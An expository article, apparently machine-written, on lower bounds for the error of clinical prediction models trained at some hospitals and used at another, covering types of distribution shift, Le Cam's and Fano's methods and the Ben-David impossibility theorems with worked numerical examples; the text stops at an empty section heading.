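# Lower bounds on error when a model is trained at some hospitals and used at another

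## What does a lower bound on error say about a model moved to a new hospital?

Hospitals use prediction models to estimate, from a patient's measurements, whether that patient has a disease or will come to harm. A research centre usually trains such a model on its own records, and the model often makes more errors when another hospital uses it. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026) call this the Harvard-Stanford problem in *Rural Readiness*: a model trained at either centre can make more errors on the other centre's patients than the two models make on their own centres' patients. The causes may be technical, such as different batches of chemicals for processing specimens, or they may be differences in the populations' diets, environments and genes. MIT EECS reported in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* that some of the best models in one setting were the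 worst in another.

The second hospital could train its own model. Using the example of a model that predicts tumour recurrence, Deng, Ding and colleagues (2020) object in *Representation via Representations* that separate training wastes statistical power and duplicates research spending. They add that there will always be another hospital, perhaps a small and remote one, with no records to train on. Better algorithms may recover some of the accuracy lost when a model is moved to a new hospital, and lower bounds concern the part of the loss that no algorithm can recover.

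A lower bound on error is a theorem that every learning algorithm has at least a stated error on some problem of a given kind. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, call such theorems algorithm-independent impossibility results. Engineers can use them as benchmarks, because when a method's error is close to the bound, further work on the algorithm can reduce that error only a little.

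### Hospitals as distributions

Let $X$ be what a hospital records about a patient, such as lab results and vital signs, and let $Y$ be the outcome, which here is mostly yes or no. A domain is a joint distribution of $X$ and $Y$, which determines how common each kind of patient is and how often each kind has the outcome. The source domains $P_1$ to $P_K$ are the hospitals that supply training data, with $n$ records from each. The target domain $Q$ is the hospital where doctors will use the model.

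Under covariate shift, the distribution of $X$ changes while the distribution of $Y$ given $X$ stays the same. For example, a hospital in a retirement town treats older patients, but an 80-year-old with given lab results has the same risk there as anywhere else. Clinical researchers often use the term case-mix shift. *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models* (Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) lists ageing patients among its causes.

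Under concept shift, the distribution of $Y$ given $X$ changes. Suppose the target hospital starts giving antibiotics earlier. Patients with the same vital signs on arrival now die less often, so a model that learned the old relationship overstates their risk. In *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023) treat such site-specific practices as a source of failure that is inherent in the clinical data and outside the modeller's control.

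Label shift means that the frequency of the outcome $Y$ changes while the distribution of $X$ given $Y$ stays the same. For example, the disease may be more common at the target hospital but look the same in those who have it. Label shift also changes the distribution of $Y$ given $X$. Suppose a finding is present in 80 per cent of sick patients and 10 per cent of healthy ones. If 2 per cent of patients have the disease, a patient with the finding has it with probability 14 per cent; if 20 per cent have it, the probability is 67 per cent. The new frequency alone determines how the distribution of $Y$ given $X$ changes.

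Real events mix these types of shift. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* cites the COVID-19 pandemic as a case of concept drift because it upset models that forecast how many patients a hospital will hold. But the pandemic also changed which patients came in, since people with milder illness stayed away. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* uses "covariate shift" for any change in $X$, whether or not $Y$ given $X$ stays fixed, but the theorems about covariate shift are true only when it does.

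### Error, complexity and distinguishability

The risk of a prediction rule $h$ on a domain $Q$, written $R_Q(h)$, is its expected error on $Q$. For yes/no outcomes, this is the share of patients the rule misclassifies. Some of this error is unavoidable, because the recorded measurements may not determine the outcome, or the model class $H$, the set of rules the algorithm chooses from, may contain no good rule. Excess risk leaves out this part by subtracting the lowest risk of any rule in $H$. If a model misclassifies 14 per cent of the target hospital's patients and the best rule in its class would misclassify 9 per cent, its excess risk is 5 percentage points.

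Richer classes need more data. The usual measure of richness is the VC dimension $d$ (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), the size of the largest set of cases that the class can label in every possible way. For example, suppose patients are plotted by two lab values and each rule is a straight line with "yes" on one side and "no" on the other. These rules can label three patients who do not lie on one line in all eight possible ways, but they cannot label any four patients in all sixteen, so the VC dimension is 3. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020) give this example in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* and warn against measuring richness by counting parameters, because a class of sine curves with one adjustable number has infinite VC dimension.

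KL divergence, short for Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how easily samples from one distribution can be told from samples from another. It is the average, over draws from the first distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{P}\left[\ln\frac{P(x,y)}{Q(x,y)}\right].$$

The divergence between two hospitals adds up over independent records. If the hospitals differ only in how often an outcome occurs, 10 per cent against 12 per cent, the divergence is about 0.002 per record. It then takes about 500 records for the total to reach 1, roughly the level at which the two become easy to tell apart. If the frequencies are 10 and 30 per cent, nine records are enough. Proofs of lower bounds use pairs of hospitals that need different predictions but have records that are hard to tell apart.

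### The minimax formula

Most of the bounds concern the minimax risk. For a model trained at $K$ hospitals and used at another, it is

$$\inf_{A}\;\sup_{(P_1,\dots,P_K,\,Q)\,\in\,\mathcal{P}}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[R_Q(\hat h_A)-\min_{h\in H}R_Q(h)\Big],$$

where $\hat h_A$ is the rule that algorithm $A$ produces from the data. Aloud: the infimum over algorithms of the supremum over problems of the expected excess risk at the target. A problem is one complete choice of source hospitals and target hospital, and $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of problems that the assumptions allow. Fix an algorithm, average its excess risk over the random draw of records, and find the problem in $\mathcal{P}$ on which that average is highest. Do the same for every algorithm. The minimax risk is the lowest of these worst cases. Lucas, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical bounds on estimation error for meta-learning*,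 define a quantity of this form for a learner that sees several source tasks and a few samples from a new one.

The case where a model is trained and used at the same hospital gives a standard for comparison. When some rule in the class makes no errors, the minimax risk is $\min(d/n,\,1)$ up to a constant factor, as Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) recall in *A Theory of Universal Learning*. Doubling the number of records halves the worst-case error. The sample complexity, which is the number of records needed to reach a stated error with a stated probability, is therefore about $d/\varepsilon$ for an error of $\varepsilon$.

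Every lower bound is stated for a particular $\mathcal{P}$, and with two or more hospitals the choice of $\mathcal{P}$ matters a great deal. If it contains every conceivable combination of sources and target, the formula gives a discouraging answer. Dwork and colleagues imagine identical source hospitals and a target that differs markedly from them, which leaves little reason to expect anything learned at the sources to carry over. Useful theorems restrict $\mathcal{P}$, for instance to covariate shift, or to sources and targets that share a good predictor.

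### Why a poor guarantee does not prove a task hard

Much of the older theory runs in the other direction and offers upper bounds, guarantees that some algorithm achieves a certain error. In the best-known version, which Redko and colleagues credit to Ben-David and co-workers, every rule $h$ in the class satisfies

$$R_Q(h)\;\le\;R_P(h)+D(P,Q)+\lambda,$$

apart from a term for the finite number of records. The distance $D$ compares patients only. For each pair of rules in the class, take the share of source patients on whom the two disagree and the corresponding share of target patients; $D$ is the largest gap between these shares. The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single rule attains. A large $\lambda$ means that no rule serves both hospitals well.

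The right-hand side can be large even when the task is easy. Suppose a lab value runs from 0 to 1 and, at both hospitals, patients have the disease exactly when their value is above 0.5. The source's patients are spread evenly over the scale, while the target is a referral centre whose patients all have values between 0.9 and 1. The rule "above 0.5" classifies every patient correctly at both hospitals, so its source error and $\lambda$ are zero. But the cut-offs 0.9 and 1 classify all of the target's patients differently and only a tenth of the source's, so $D$ is 0.9. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the rule's target error is at most 90 per cent, when it is actually zero.

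A bound can also be loose because the target hospital treats kinds of patients who never appear at the source, such as children when the model was trained on adults. The source distribution then doesn't determine an outcome rate for those patients. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2025) shows that this makes the concept-shift term in earlier bounds arbitrary, so the bounds are loose and can't be estimated from samples. To fix this, the paper compares each source patient with similar target patients instead of identical ones.

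A weak guarantee may thus reflect a crude measure of distance or a crude proof. Showing that the task itself is hard requires a lower bound, which applies to every algorithm, including those not yet invented. Lower bounds can also be loose, since zero is always a valid lower bound on error. The difficulty is known, up to constants, only when a lower and an upper bound fall at the same rate as the number of records grows.

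### What the new hospital supplies

How high the limit lies depends heavily on the data available from the target, and four situations recur.

With no target data, the model must work at the new hospital without being adapted to it, as in the remote hospital that Deng and colleagues have in mind. With unlabelled target data, the new hospital supplies patients' measurements but not their outcomes, perhaps because follow-up takes a year. An algorithm can then compare the patient mixes and give more weight to source patients who resemble the target's, but the records contain no direct evidence of a different treatment policy. Most of the impossibility results that Redko and colleagues tabulate concern this unlabelled case.

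In the remaining two situations, the target hospital has $m$ labelled records, either a few or many. "Many" means enough to train a good model from those records alone. Dwork and colleagues give the standard requirement as about $d/\varepsilon^2$ records for an excess risk of $\varepsilon$, or $d/\varepsilon$ if some rule in the class makes no errors. For $d=10$ and an excess risk of 5 percentage points, that is on the order of 4,000 records in the first case and 200 in the second, ignoring constants and the allowance for an unlucky sample. With only a few labelled records, the question is how far data from other hospitals can make up the shortfall.

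Outside data can also increase error. The survey by Redko and colleagues gives the weight on source records that minimises an upper bound on error. This weight drops to zero once $m$ reaches about $d/A^2$, where $A$ is the total divergence between the hospitals, in essence $D+\lambda$. At that point the sampling error of the local records, about $\sqrt{d/m}$, is no larger than the mismatch that outside records introduce. With $d=10$ and $A=0.1$, the weight reaches zero at about 1,000 local records.

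Elayan and colleagues found a similar pattern in Swedish registry data on 166,394 heart-attack patients, of whom 351 had a cardiac arrest outside hospital within 90 days of discharge. They treated records from before a change in case mix as the source and later records as the target. They measured the calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are neither too extreme nor too moderate. When the target sample was too small and the change in case mix was partial, a model that also used reweighted source records did best, with a slope of 0.98. When the target sample was large enough, a model trained on it alone had a slope of 0.95, compared with 0.92 for the reweighted model. The differences are small and there were few cardiac arrests, so these results illustrate the pattern but hardly test it.

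### Error that more records cannot remove

In the ordinary formula $d/n$, the error shrinks to zero as the number of records grows. The same is true of some transfer problems. Elayan and colleagues note that under covariate shift, unlimited data recover the correct model if the patient populations overlap somewhat. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* adds that the model must be flexible enough to express the true relationship between inputs and outcome. A model that is too rigid may fit well only for some kinds of patient, in which case its accuracy at the target hospital depends on whether the hospital treats those kinds.

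In other problems, the lower bound does not shrink to zero as $n$ and $K$ grow. Suppose a fifth of the target's patients arrive with a certain pattern of vital signs, and at every source hospital all such patients deteriorate. The target may follow the same treatment policy, or it may treat these patients at once, so that none deteriorates. It supplies no outcomes, so the available data are the same either way. Any rule must predict whether each of these patients will deteriorate, and each prediction is wrong under one of the two policies. Under at least one policy, the rule is therefore wrong on average for at least half the group, or 10 per cent of the target's patients. A rule chosen with knowledge of the policy would make no errors on the group. The minimax risk is thus at least 0.10 for any $n$ and $K$.

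A few labelled records from the target would settle which predictor to use there, and an assumption that rules out one of the policies might too. More source records of the same kind would not settle it, because several predictors fit all the source distributions even when those distributions are known exactly. Dwork and colleagues make this point in general terms. Lucas and colleagues prove a related result for a finite collection of possible tasks. If the sources cover too little of the collection, the lower bound does not depend on $n$ and stays above zero unless the new task supplies enough samples of its own.

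### What a worst case does not claim

A minimax lower bound of 10 per cent means that every algorithm has an expected excess risk of at least 10 per cent, or arbitrarily close to it, on some problems in $\mathcal{P}$. The next hospital need not be one of those problems, so the bound is not a forecast of the excess risk there. *On the Learning Curves of Revenue Maximization* (2026), a paper on learning prices from samples, points out that a proof of this kind may choose a new hard distribution at every sample size. A real hospital's distribution, however, stays more or less the same as its records accumulate.

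The difference can be large. Suppose an algorithm chooses among 1,000 fixed scoring rules, one of which is always right, and every wrong rule errs on at least 5 per cent of patients at a particular hospital. The probability that any wrong rule fits all $n$ training records is then at most $1000\times0.95^n$, by an argument that Bousquet and colleagues give for finite classes. This bound is 3.5 per cent at 200 records and about one in a million at 400. The worst-case formula guarantees only that the error halves between 200 and 400 records, because at 400 it allows for a different hospital, where the wrong rules are harder to detect. Bousquet and colleagues call the worst-case standard too pessimistic to explain practical machine learning, and *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review of how error falls with sample size, agrees. *Seer* (2026), a paper on predicting such curves, finds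 the theory of limited use for estimating how many more examples an application needs.

The worst case still matters in medicine. Lucas and colleagues single out diagnosis as a field where it is particularly important, though they concede that their bounds may be too pessimistic because they assume only a weak relation between tasks. The main alternative is a Bayesian analysis, which averages the error over a prior distribution of problems. This requires choosing how likely each kind of hospital is, and that choice is hard to defend for a remote clinic that has never shared a record. A hospital can measure an error below a minimax bound without refuting the theorem, because it may be one of the easier members of $\mathcal{P}$ or satisfy a further assumption that would lower the bound.

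## How is a limit on every possible algorithm proved?

To prove a limit on every algorithm at once, a mathematician constructs two or more worlds, each a complete choice of source and target distributions, that call for different predictions but produce almost the same records. Any algorithm then behaves almost the same way in all of them and must do badly in at least one. In the previous section's example of two treatment policies, the records were identical. A few labelled records from the target hospital give some evidence about which world is real, and the mathematician has to measure how much.

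### A lab value whose average may differ

Suppose two hospitals measure the same lab value, with a standard deviation of 10 at both. The source hospital's mean is set to 0, and the target hospital's mean $\theta$ is between −3 and 3. The model predicts the same number $c$ for every target patient, so its expected squared error is $100+(c-\theta)^2$. The 100 remains whatever $c$ is, so the excess risk is $(c-\theta)^2$, the squared error of $c$ as an estimate of $\theta$.

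Now let the target supply no records, and compare a world where $\theta=3$ with a world where $\theta=-3$. The source hospital is the same in both, so any algorithm produces the same $c$ in both. The average of its two errors is

$$\tfrac12\left[(c-3)^2+(c+3)^2\right]=c^2+9\;\ge\;9.$$

The larger of two errors is at least their average, so every estimator has a worst-case squared error of at least 9. The same bound applies to an algorithm that picks $c$ partly at random, because the inequality holds for each $c$ it might pick. The argument doesn't depend on the number of source records $n$, so it holds even with infinite source data. Predicting the source mean, $c=0$, never gives a squared error above 9, so the minimax risk is exactly 9.

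The average of $m$ local records has an expected squared error of $100/m$, which is 9.1 for 11 records and 8.3 for 12. About 11 local records are therefore as useful as any amount of source data. An analyst who uses the source mean with 11 or fewer local records and the local average with 12 or more has a worst-case error of $\min(9,\,100/m)$. Another way of combining the two might do better, and proving a lower bound means showing that none can do much better.

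### Le Cam's two-world method

The standard tool for proving such a limit is the statistician Lucien Le Cam's method. *Sample complexity of weak-signal latent-variable models* (2026) uses it, and *Information Theoretic Minimax Lower Bounds* (Rogers, 2018) sets out the steps for the mean of a normal distribution. The steps for the lab value are as follows.

The two worlds have $\theta=s$ and $\theta=-s$, for some $s$ up to 3. Any estimator can be used to test which world is real, by guessing $s$ if the estimate is positive and $-s$ otherwise. If the guess is wrong, the estimate is on the wrong side of zero and misses $\theta$ by at least $s$. The expected squared error is therefore at least $s^2$ times the probability of a wrong guess, so proving that no test is reliable also proves that no estimator is very accurate.

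Rogers proves that every test based on $m$ records errs in at least one of the two worlds with probability at least $\tfrac14 e^{-m\,\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL is the divergence per record. For two normal distributions with standard deviation 10 and means $2s$ apart, the divergence is $(2s)^2/200=s^2/50$. Source records have the same distribution in both worlds, so they add nothing to the exponent, however many there are. Multiplying the two pieces gives

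$$\text{worst-case error}\;\ge\;\frac{s^2}{4}\,e^{-m s^2/50}.$$

The proof can use whichever $s$ makes the right-hand side largest. When the worlds are farther apart, a wrong guess produces a larger error, but the worlds are also easier to tell apart from the records. The right-hand side is largest at $s^2=50/m$, which gives a lower bound of $4.6/m$. This $s$ is within the limit of 3 only when there are at least six local records. With fewer, the best choice is $s=3$, and the bound falls from 2.25 with no records to 0.91 with five. At every $m$, the lower bound is at least 1/22 of $\min(9,\,100/m)$, so the minimax risk is of the order of $\min(9,\,100/m)$. The permitted difference between the hospitals caps the error when local records are few, and with more records the error falls in proportion to $1/m$.

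Lower bounds for much richer models have the same form. *Transfer learning for piecewise-constant mean estimation* (2023) finds in its own bound, and in several earlier ones, a minimum of two quantities: the error from target data alone and the contrast between source and target. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning*, consider $K$ hospitals with about $n$ records each, where every hospital wants a model of its own. Let $R$ be the typical distance between a hospital's best parameters and the average over hospitals. For smooth, strongly convex losses, their lower bound is of the order

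$$\min\!\left(R^2,\;\frac1n\right)+\frac{1}{Kn}.$$

The last term is the error that would remain if all the hospitals were identical. One shared model reaches this order when $R^2$ is below about $1/n$, and separate local training reaches it when $R^2$ is larger.

Comparing two worlds can also show that a flexible model learns slowly. In *Minimax Theory*, Lafferty, Liu and Wasserman (2010) estimate the height of a curve at one point, assuming only that its slope is limited. In a hospital, the curve might give the average outcome for each level of a lab value. The curve is flat in one world and has a small bump of width $w$ at that point in the other. The bump's height is proportional to $w$, but the divergence per record is proportional to $w^3$, because few patients fall under the bump and most of those are where it is low. Setting the total divergence over $n$ records to a constant gives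 an error of order $n^{-1/3}$, which a simple average within bins achieves. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as many records, or 32 times as many with three features instead of one.

### Fano's inequality and packings

Le Cam's method only tests which of two worlds is true, so its bound is often too weak when the model has many parameters. Suppose the target hospital wants to estimate the means of $d$ independent lab values, each with a standard deviation of 10. The local averages have a total squared error of $100d/m$. Le Cam's method gives a lower bound of only $4.6/m$, however large $d$ is, because the divergence depends on the total distance between the two worlds and not on how many lab values contribute to it.

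The remedy is a packing: a set of $J$ worlds whose parameters all lie at least $2\delta$ apart, while the divergence between any two is at most $\alpha$ per record. In the standard form that Lucas and colleagues quote for comparison with their own bound for learners that also see several source tasks, the result for $m$ records is

$$\text{worst-case squared error}\;\ge\;\delta^2\left(1-\frac{m\alpha+\ln 2}{\ln J}\right).$$

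The proof again turns the estimator into a guess, this time by choosing the world nearest to the estimate. If the guess is wrong, the estimate is off by at least $\delta$. Now imagine that chance picks the real world, with equal probability for each of the $J$. Fano's inequality, a result from information theory, bounds the probability of a wrong guess from below:

$$\Pr(\text{wrong guess})\;\ge\;1-\frac{I+\ln 2}{\ln J}.$$

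Here $\ln J$ is the initial uncertainty, and $I$, the mutual information, is how much of it the guess removes. With 1,024 worlds, the initial uncertainty is 10 bits. If the records reveal 4 bits, the guess is wrong at least half the time, since $1-(4+1)/10=0.5$. Scarlett and Cevher explain how to bound $I$ without knowing the algorithm. A guess computed from the records cannot contain more information than the records do, and the total information in independent records is at most the sum of the information in each. Each record contributes at most $\alpha$, so $I$ is at most $m\alpha$.

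The hard part is finding a good packing, which Scarlett and Cevher call "somewhat of an art". The worlds should be numerous and hard to tell apart from the data, yet far enough apart that mistaking one for another causes a large error. For the $d$ lab values, let each mean be either 0 or $t$. This gives $2^d$ worlds, but some differ in only one lab value and are too close together. The Varshamov-Gilbert lemma, which Lafferty and colleagues prove, guarantees that for $d\ge 8$ we can keep at least $2^{d/8}$ worlds, any two of which differ in at least $d/8$ values. The squared distance between any two of these worlds is then at least $t^2d/8$, and the divergence per record is at most $t^2d/200$.

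Since $\ln J$ also grows in proportion to $d$, the ratio in Fano's inequality stays fixed when $t^2$ is a fixed multiple of $1/m$. With $t^2=4.3/m$ and at least 32 lab values, the guess is wrong at least half the time, and the lower bound is about $0.07\,d/m$. The error of the local averages is also proportional to $d/m$, so this is the best possible rate.

Patrice Assouad's hypercube method suits this example better. It treats each lab value as a separate two-world test and adds up the errors, which gives $4.6\,d/m$. *Two New Families of Local Asymptotically Minimax Lower Bounds in Parameter Estimation* (2024) describes the method as an extension of Le Cam's test to multiple points.

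### When the usual estimator remains the best one

In *Statistical Estimation Under Distribution Shift*, Chao and Dobriban (2023) found an important case where a high limit on accuracy does not mean that the problem needs a new algorithm. They study shifts in which every record changes a little, as when hospitals prepare or photograph tissue samples differently. They measure the shift by the Wasserstein distance, which is the typical gap (in their version, the root mean square) between values in the two distributions when the values are paired to be as close as possible.

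The analyst has $n$ shifted records and wants to estimate the mean of the unshifted distribution under squared error. Chao and Dobriban prove that the sample mean is exactly minimax optimal for every size of shift. If all the lab values move by the same amount, up to 3, the minimax risk is $9+100/n$. If an adversary can see the whole sample and move the records in a coordinated way, the minimax risk is $(3+10/\sqrt n)^2$. With 100 records, the two risks are 10 and 16. The second is higher because the adversary pushes the average further in whichever direction it already errs.

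Suppose all the records share a shift that is equally likely to be $+3$ or $-3$, and the analyst knows nothing about $\theta$ in advance. The records then fit a true mean 3 below their average as well as one 3 above it, so the best estimate is the average. The shift adds 9 to both the error of the sample mean and the limit for every algorithm, because the analyst cannot tell its direction from the records. A dozen local measurements would help this hospital more than any new way of processing the shifted records.

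Chao and Dobriban obtain the same kind of result for linear regression, where least squares remains exactly optimal for prediction error. In a related case, Ge, Tang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation Is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* that classical maximum likelihood on source data alone is minimax optimal under covariate shift when the model class contains the true relationship.

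Other kinds of shift call for a different estimator. If a small fraction of records may be arbitrarily wrong while the rest are untouched, a single extreme value can change the sample mean by any amount, so statisticians use medians and similar methods. The usual estimator can also fail when every record moves slightly. For values spread evenly over a band of known width, the best estimate of the centre without any shift is the midpoint between the smallest and largest records, but it is sensitive to small movements at the edges. When records can move separately by more than about $1/n$ of the band's width, the ordinary average has the better guarantee.

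### Constants and matching algorithms

These proofs usually establish how error depends on the number of records and say much less about its actual size. The single lab value is simple enough to show the gap:

| Worst-case squared error | No local records | 11 local records | 100 local records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le Cam bound, using KL divergence | 2.25 | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| Le Cam bound, using total variation | 4.5 | 1.4 | 0.17 |
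| Minimax risk | 9 | 4.1 | 0.72 to 0.90 |
| Weighted average of source and local means | 9 | 4.5 | 0.90 |
| Better of source mean and local average | 9 | 9 | 1.0 |

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. *High-probability minimax lower bounds* (2024) states Le Cam's result in terms of total variation. This form is sharper but often harder to compute, and with 11 local records it still gives only about a third of the true limit.

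Le Cam's method loses accuracy when it replaces the estimate with a guess, because it counts every wrong guess as an error of only $s$ and every right guess as no error. Considering only two worlds does not cause this loss. Casella and Strawderman (1981), in *Estimating a Bounded Normal Mean*, proved that when the possible range of the mean is narrow compared with the sampling error, the two ends of the range are exactly the worst case. *Comparisons of Estimators of a Bounded Normal Mean under SEL* gives the cut-off as a half-width of 1.0567 standard errors, and the lab value stays within it for up to 12 local records. The optimal estimate is then $3\tanh(0.03\,m\bar x)$, where $\bar x$ is the local average.

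An analyst hardly needs the exact formula, because the best linear estimate for problems of this kind has a risk within 25 per cent of the minimax risk, as Donoho, Liu and MacGibbon proved in *Minimax Risk Over Hyperrectangles, and Implications*. The weighted average in the table gives the local mean a weight of $9/(9+100/m)$, which is about one half at 11 records.

Researchers may also not know whether any algorithm reaches the lower bound. For the evenly spread values, Chao and Dobriban report that Le Cam's method does not give the correct rate when each record can move independently. They obtained a better bound by smoothing the edges of the band, but a gap remained for shifts of intermediate size.

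They found another gap when estimating a probability density at a single point. For a density with two derivatives and a shift of size $\varepsilon$ that is not too small, their lower bound was of order $\varepsilon^{1.6}$ and their upper bound of order $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon=0.01$ the two differ by a factor of about 16, ignoring constants. They conjectured that the lower bound was the loose one. *Solving a Research Problem in Mathematical Statistics with AI Assistance* (2025) later addressed nonparametric estimation under Wasserstein shift and reported a solution found with the help of AI.

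## Can success be guaranteed at a new hospital that supplies no labelled records?

The two-world method gives its most discouraging results when the target hospital shares its patients' measurements but not their outcomes. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues analysed this case for yes/no outcomes in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (2010). The algorithm receives $n$ labelled records from one source hospital and $u$ unlabelled records from the target.

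Ben-David and colleagues considered three assumptions that analysts often make. The first is that the two hospitals treat similar patients, so the distance $D$ is small. The second is that one rule in the class predicts well at both, so $\lambda$ is small. The third is covariate shift, which means that patients with the same measurements have the same risk at either hospital. The first two are enough together, because the upper bound $R_P(h)+D+\lambda$ is then low for any rule with a low source error. But $\lambda$ depends on outcomes that the target has not supplied, and doctors may find covariate shift easier to judge. Ben-David and colleagues proved, however, that covariate shift cannot replace either of the first two assumptions.

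### Interleaved lab values

In a hospital version of their first example, a lab value has 2,000 possible readings, numbered from low to high. The source hospital's device gives only odd-numbered readings and the target's device only even-numbered ones, and each hospital's 1,000 readings are equally common. No source patient has the disease and every target patient does. The class consists of cut-off rules, which predict disease for every reading below some point.

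Covariate shift holds because no reading occurs at both hospitals, so none can have two different risks. The patient mixes are also almost identical as measured by $D$. Two cut-offs disagree only about patients whose readings fall between them, and the numbers of odd and even readings in any such range differ by at most one, so $D$ is 0.001. Each hospital also has a cut-off that makes no errors. But a cut-off trained at the source predicts that nobody has the disease, which is wrong for every patient at the target. No cut-off is accurate at both hospitals, and $\lambda$ is 1.

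Detailed patient records have a similar effect, although real devices do not divide up the readings like this. With dozens of measurements per patient, hardly any record from one hospital recurs exactly at the other, so almost any pattern of outcomes in the two samples is consistent with covariate shift. The example also holds if the source hospital occasionally sees even-numbered readings. Ben-David and colleagues note that these readings can be very rare there, in which case a sample of limited size will usually miss them.

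### The two impossibility theorems

The theorem about similar patients covers any class $H$ with finite VC dimension when the number of possible patient records is infinite. For every $\varepsilon>0$, there are a source hospital and a target patient mix with $D\le\varepsilon$ such that, for every algorithm and all sample sizes $n$ and $u$, some assignment of outcomes to the target's patients satisfies covariate shift and gives

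$$\Pr\left[R_Q(\hat h)\ge\tfrac12\right]\;\ge\;\tfrac12.$$

The theorem about a shared good rule assumes $\lambda\le\varepsilon$ instead of $D\le\varepsilon$ and reaches the same inequality. It requires that, within some group of patients, the rules in $H$ produce more than two different sets of "yes" predictions and that these sets are nested, as they are for cut-offs. Some rule in $H$ then has a target error of at most $\varepsilon$, but no algorithm is guaranteed to do better than tossing a coin for each patient.

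To prove the theorem about similar patients, Ben-David and colleagues keep the interleaved source hospital and compare two targets, one where every patient has the disease and one where none does. The algorithm receives the same records for both targets. If its rule predicts disease for a share $a$ of the target's patients, its error is $1-a$ at the first target and $a$ at the second, so at least one of the errors is one half or more. Because this holds for every possible sample, the error at one of the two targets is at least one half with probability at least one half.

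This proof uses only two targets, so for any algorithm, one of the two must cause it to fail at infinitely many sample sizes. This largely answers the objection that a worst-case proof may use a different hard problem at every sample size.

### Reweighting can help or harm

An obvious way to use unlabelled records from the target hospital is to give more weight to source patients who resemble the target's. Ben-David and colleagues constructed two tasks in which the algorithm receives the same data, but reweighting helps in one and hurts in the other.

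Suppose the source's patients are spread evenly over lab values from 0 to 1. Everyone below 0.85 or above 0.95 has the disease, and nobody in between does. All of the target's patients have values above 0.95. The best cut-off on the unweighted source data is 0.85, which misclassifies only the top 5 per cent of source patients. Reweighting puts all the weight on those patients, so the reweighted rule predicts disease for everyone at the target.

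| | Every target patient has the disease | No target patient has the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Target error of the unweighted rule | 100% | 0% |
| Target error of the reweighted rule | 0% | 100% |
| $\lambda$ before reweighting | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| $\lambda$ after reweighting | 0 | 1 |

This simple version violates covariate shift when no target patient has the disease, because source patients with the same values do have it. Ben-David and colleagues fix this by interleaving the values above 0.95, as in the first example. Covariate shift then holds in both tasks and $\lambda$ stays small, which proves the theorem about a shared good rule.

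The last two rows of the table show why reweighting is risky. It reduces $D$ from 0.95 to zero in both tasks, but it can also raise $\lambda$. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, observes that this increase can be arbitrarily large and that analysts generally cannot estimate $\lambda$ without outcomes from the target hospital.

Stavropoulos leaves the source data unweighted and changes the aim of training. The algorithm looks for a rule $h$, possibly a randomised one, such that every rule $f$ in the class satisfies

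$$\Pr_Q[h(x)\ne f(x)]\;\le\;R_P(f)+s$$

for a small number $s$. Checking this condition takes source outcomes and target measurements but no target outcomes. If $h$ is wrong about a target patient, then either $f$ is wrong too or $h$ and $f$ disagree, so $R_Q(h)\le R_Q(f)+R_P(f)+s$. Taking the $f$ that does best at the two hospitals together gives $R_Q(h)\le\lambda+s$. The usual guarantee for a source-trained rule also includes the lowest source error in the class, and Stavropoulos shows how to remove this term. The $\lambda$ remains, as the theorem of 2010 requires.

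### When the source hospital sees every kind of patient

The interleaved example depends on target patients whom the source sample lacks. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner (2012) studied a source hospital that covers every kind of patient well, with each kind at least half as common there as at the target. They assumed covariate shift and an analyst who knows that all target patients have the same outcome. The analyst doesn't know which outcome it is, but one labelled record from the target would reveal it.

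Without that record, the algorithm may need an enormous sample. Let $|X|$ be the number of different patient records that can occur. Urner (2013), in *Learning with non-Standard Supervision*, gives the theorem in the following form. If $\varepsilon+\delta<1/2$, no algorithm can achieve a target error of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ on all such problems when

$$n+u\;<\;\min\!\left(\sqrt{|X|\ln 2},\;\sqrt{|X|\ln\tfrac{1}{2(\varepsilon+\delta)}}\right)-1.$$

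With 30 yes/no features, $|X|$ is about a billion. The two hospitals together must supply at least 27,000 records for an error of 10 per cent and a failure probability of 15 per cent. Every two additional features double this minimum.

In the hard case, half of the possible patient records always go with the disease and the other half never do, and no pattern distinguishes them. The target hospital treats only patients whose records fall in one half. An algorithm can find out which half only if a target patient's record exactly matches a labelled source patient's. The expected number of such matches is $nu/|X|$, or about 0.09 for 10,000 records from each hospital. Urner's proof uses the same calculation as the birthday problem, which asks how many people must be in a room before two of them probably share a birthday.

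Real diseases have more pattern than this, and a doctor would expect similar patients to have similar risks. Urner shows that an assumption of this kind reduces the number of records required, but the number still grows exponentially with the number of features. Suppose each feature runs from 0 to 1 and patients with opposite outcomes always lie at least half a unit apart. With 20 features, the same error and failure probability still require about 49,000 records. A much smaller sample can be enough if the analyst knows a simple class of rules that includes one accurate at both hospitals. The class in the hard case has no such rule because it contains only "everyone has the disease" and "nobody has the disease", each of which is wrong for half of the source hospital's patients.

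The 2010 theorems hold for any number of records, whereas this one concerns only how many are necessary. If every kind of patient is at least half as common at the source hospital as at the target, a rule's target error is at most twice its source error. Enough labelled source records would therefore solve the problem whenever the class contains the true rule. The next section covers how fast the error then falls.

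### When unlabelled target records help

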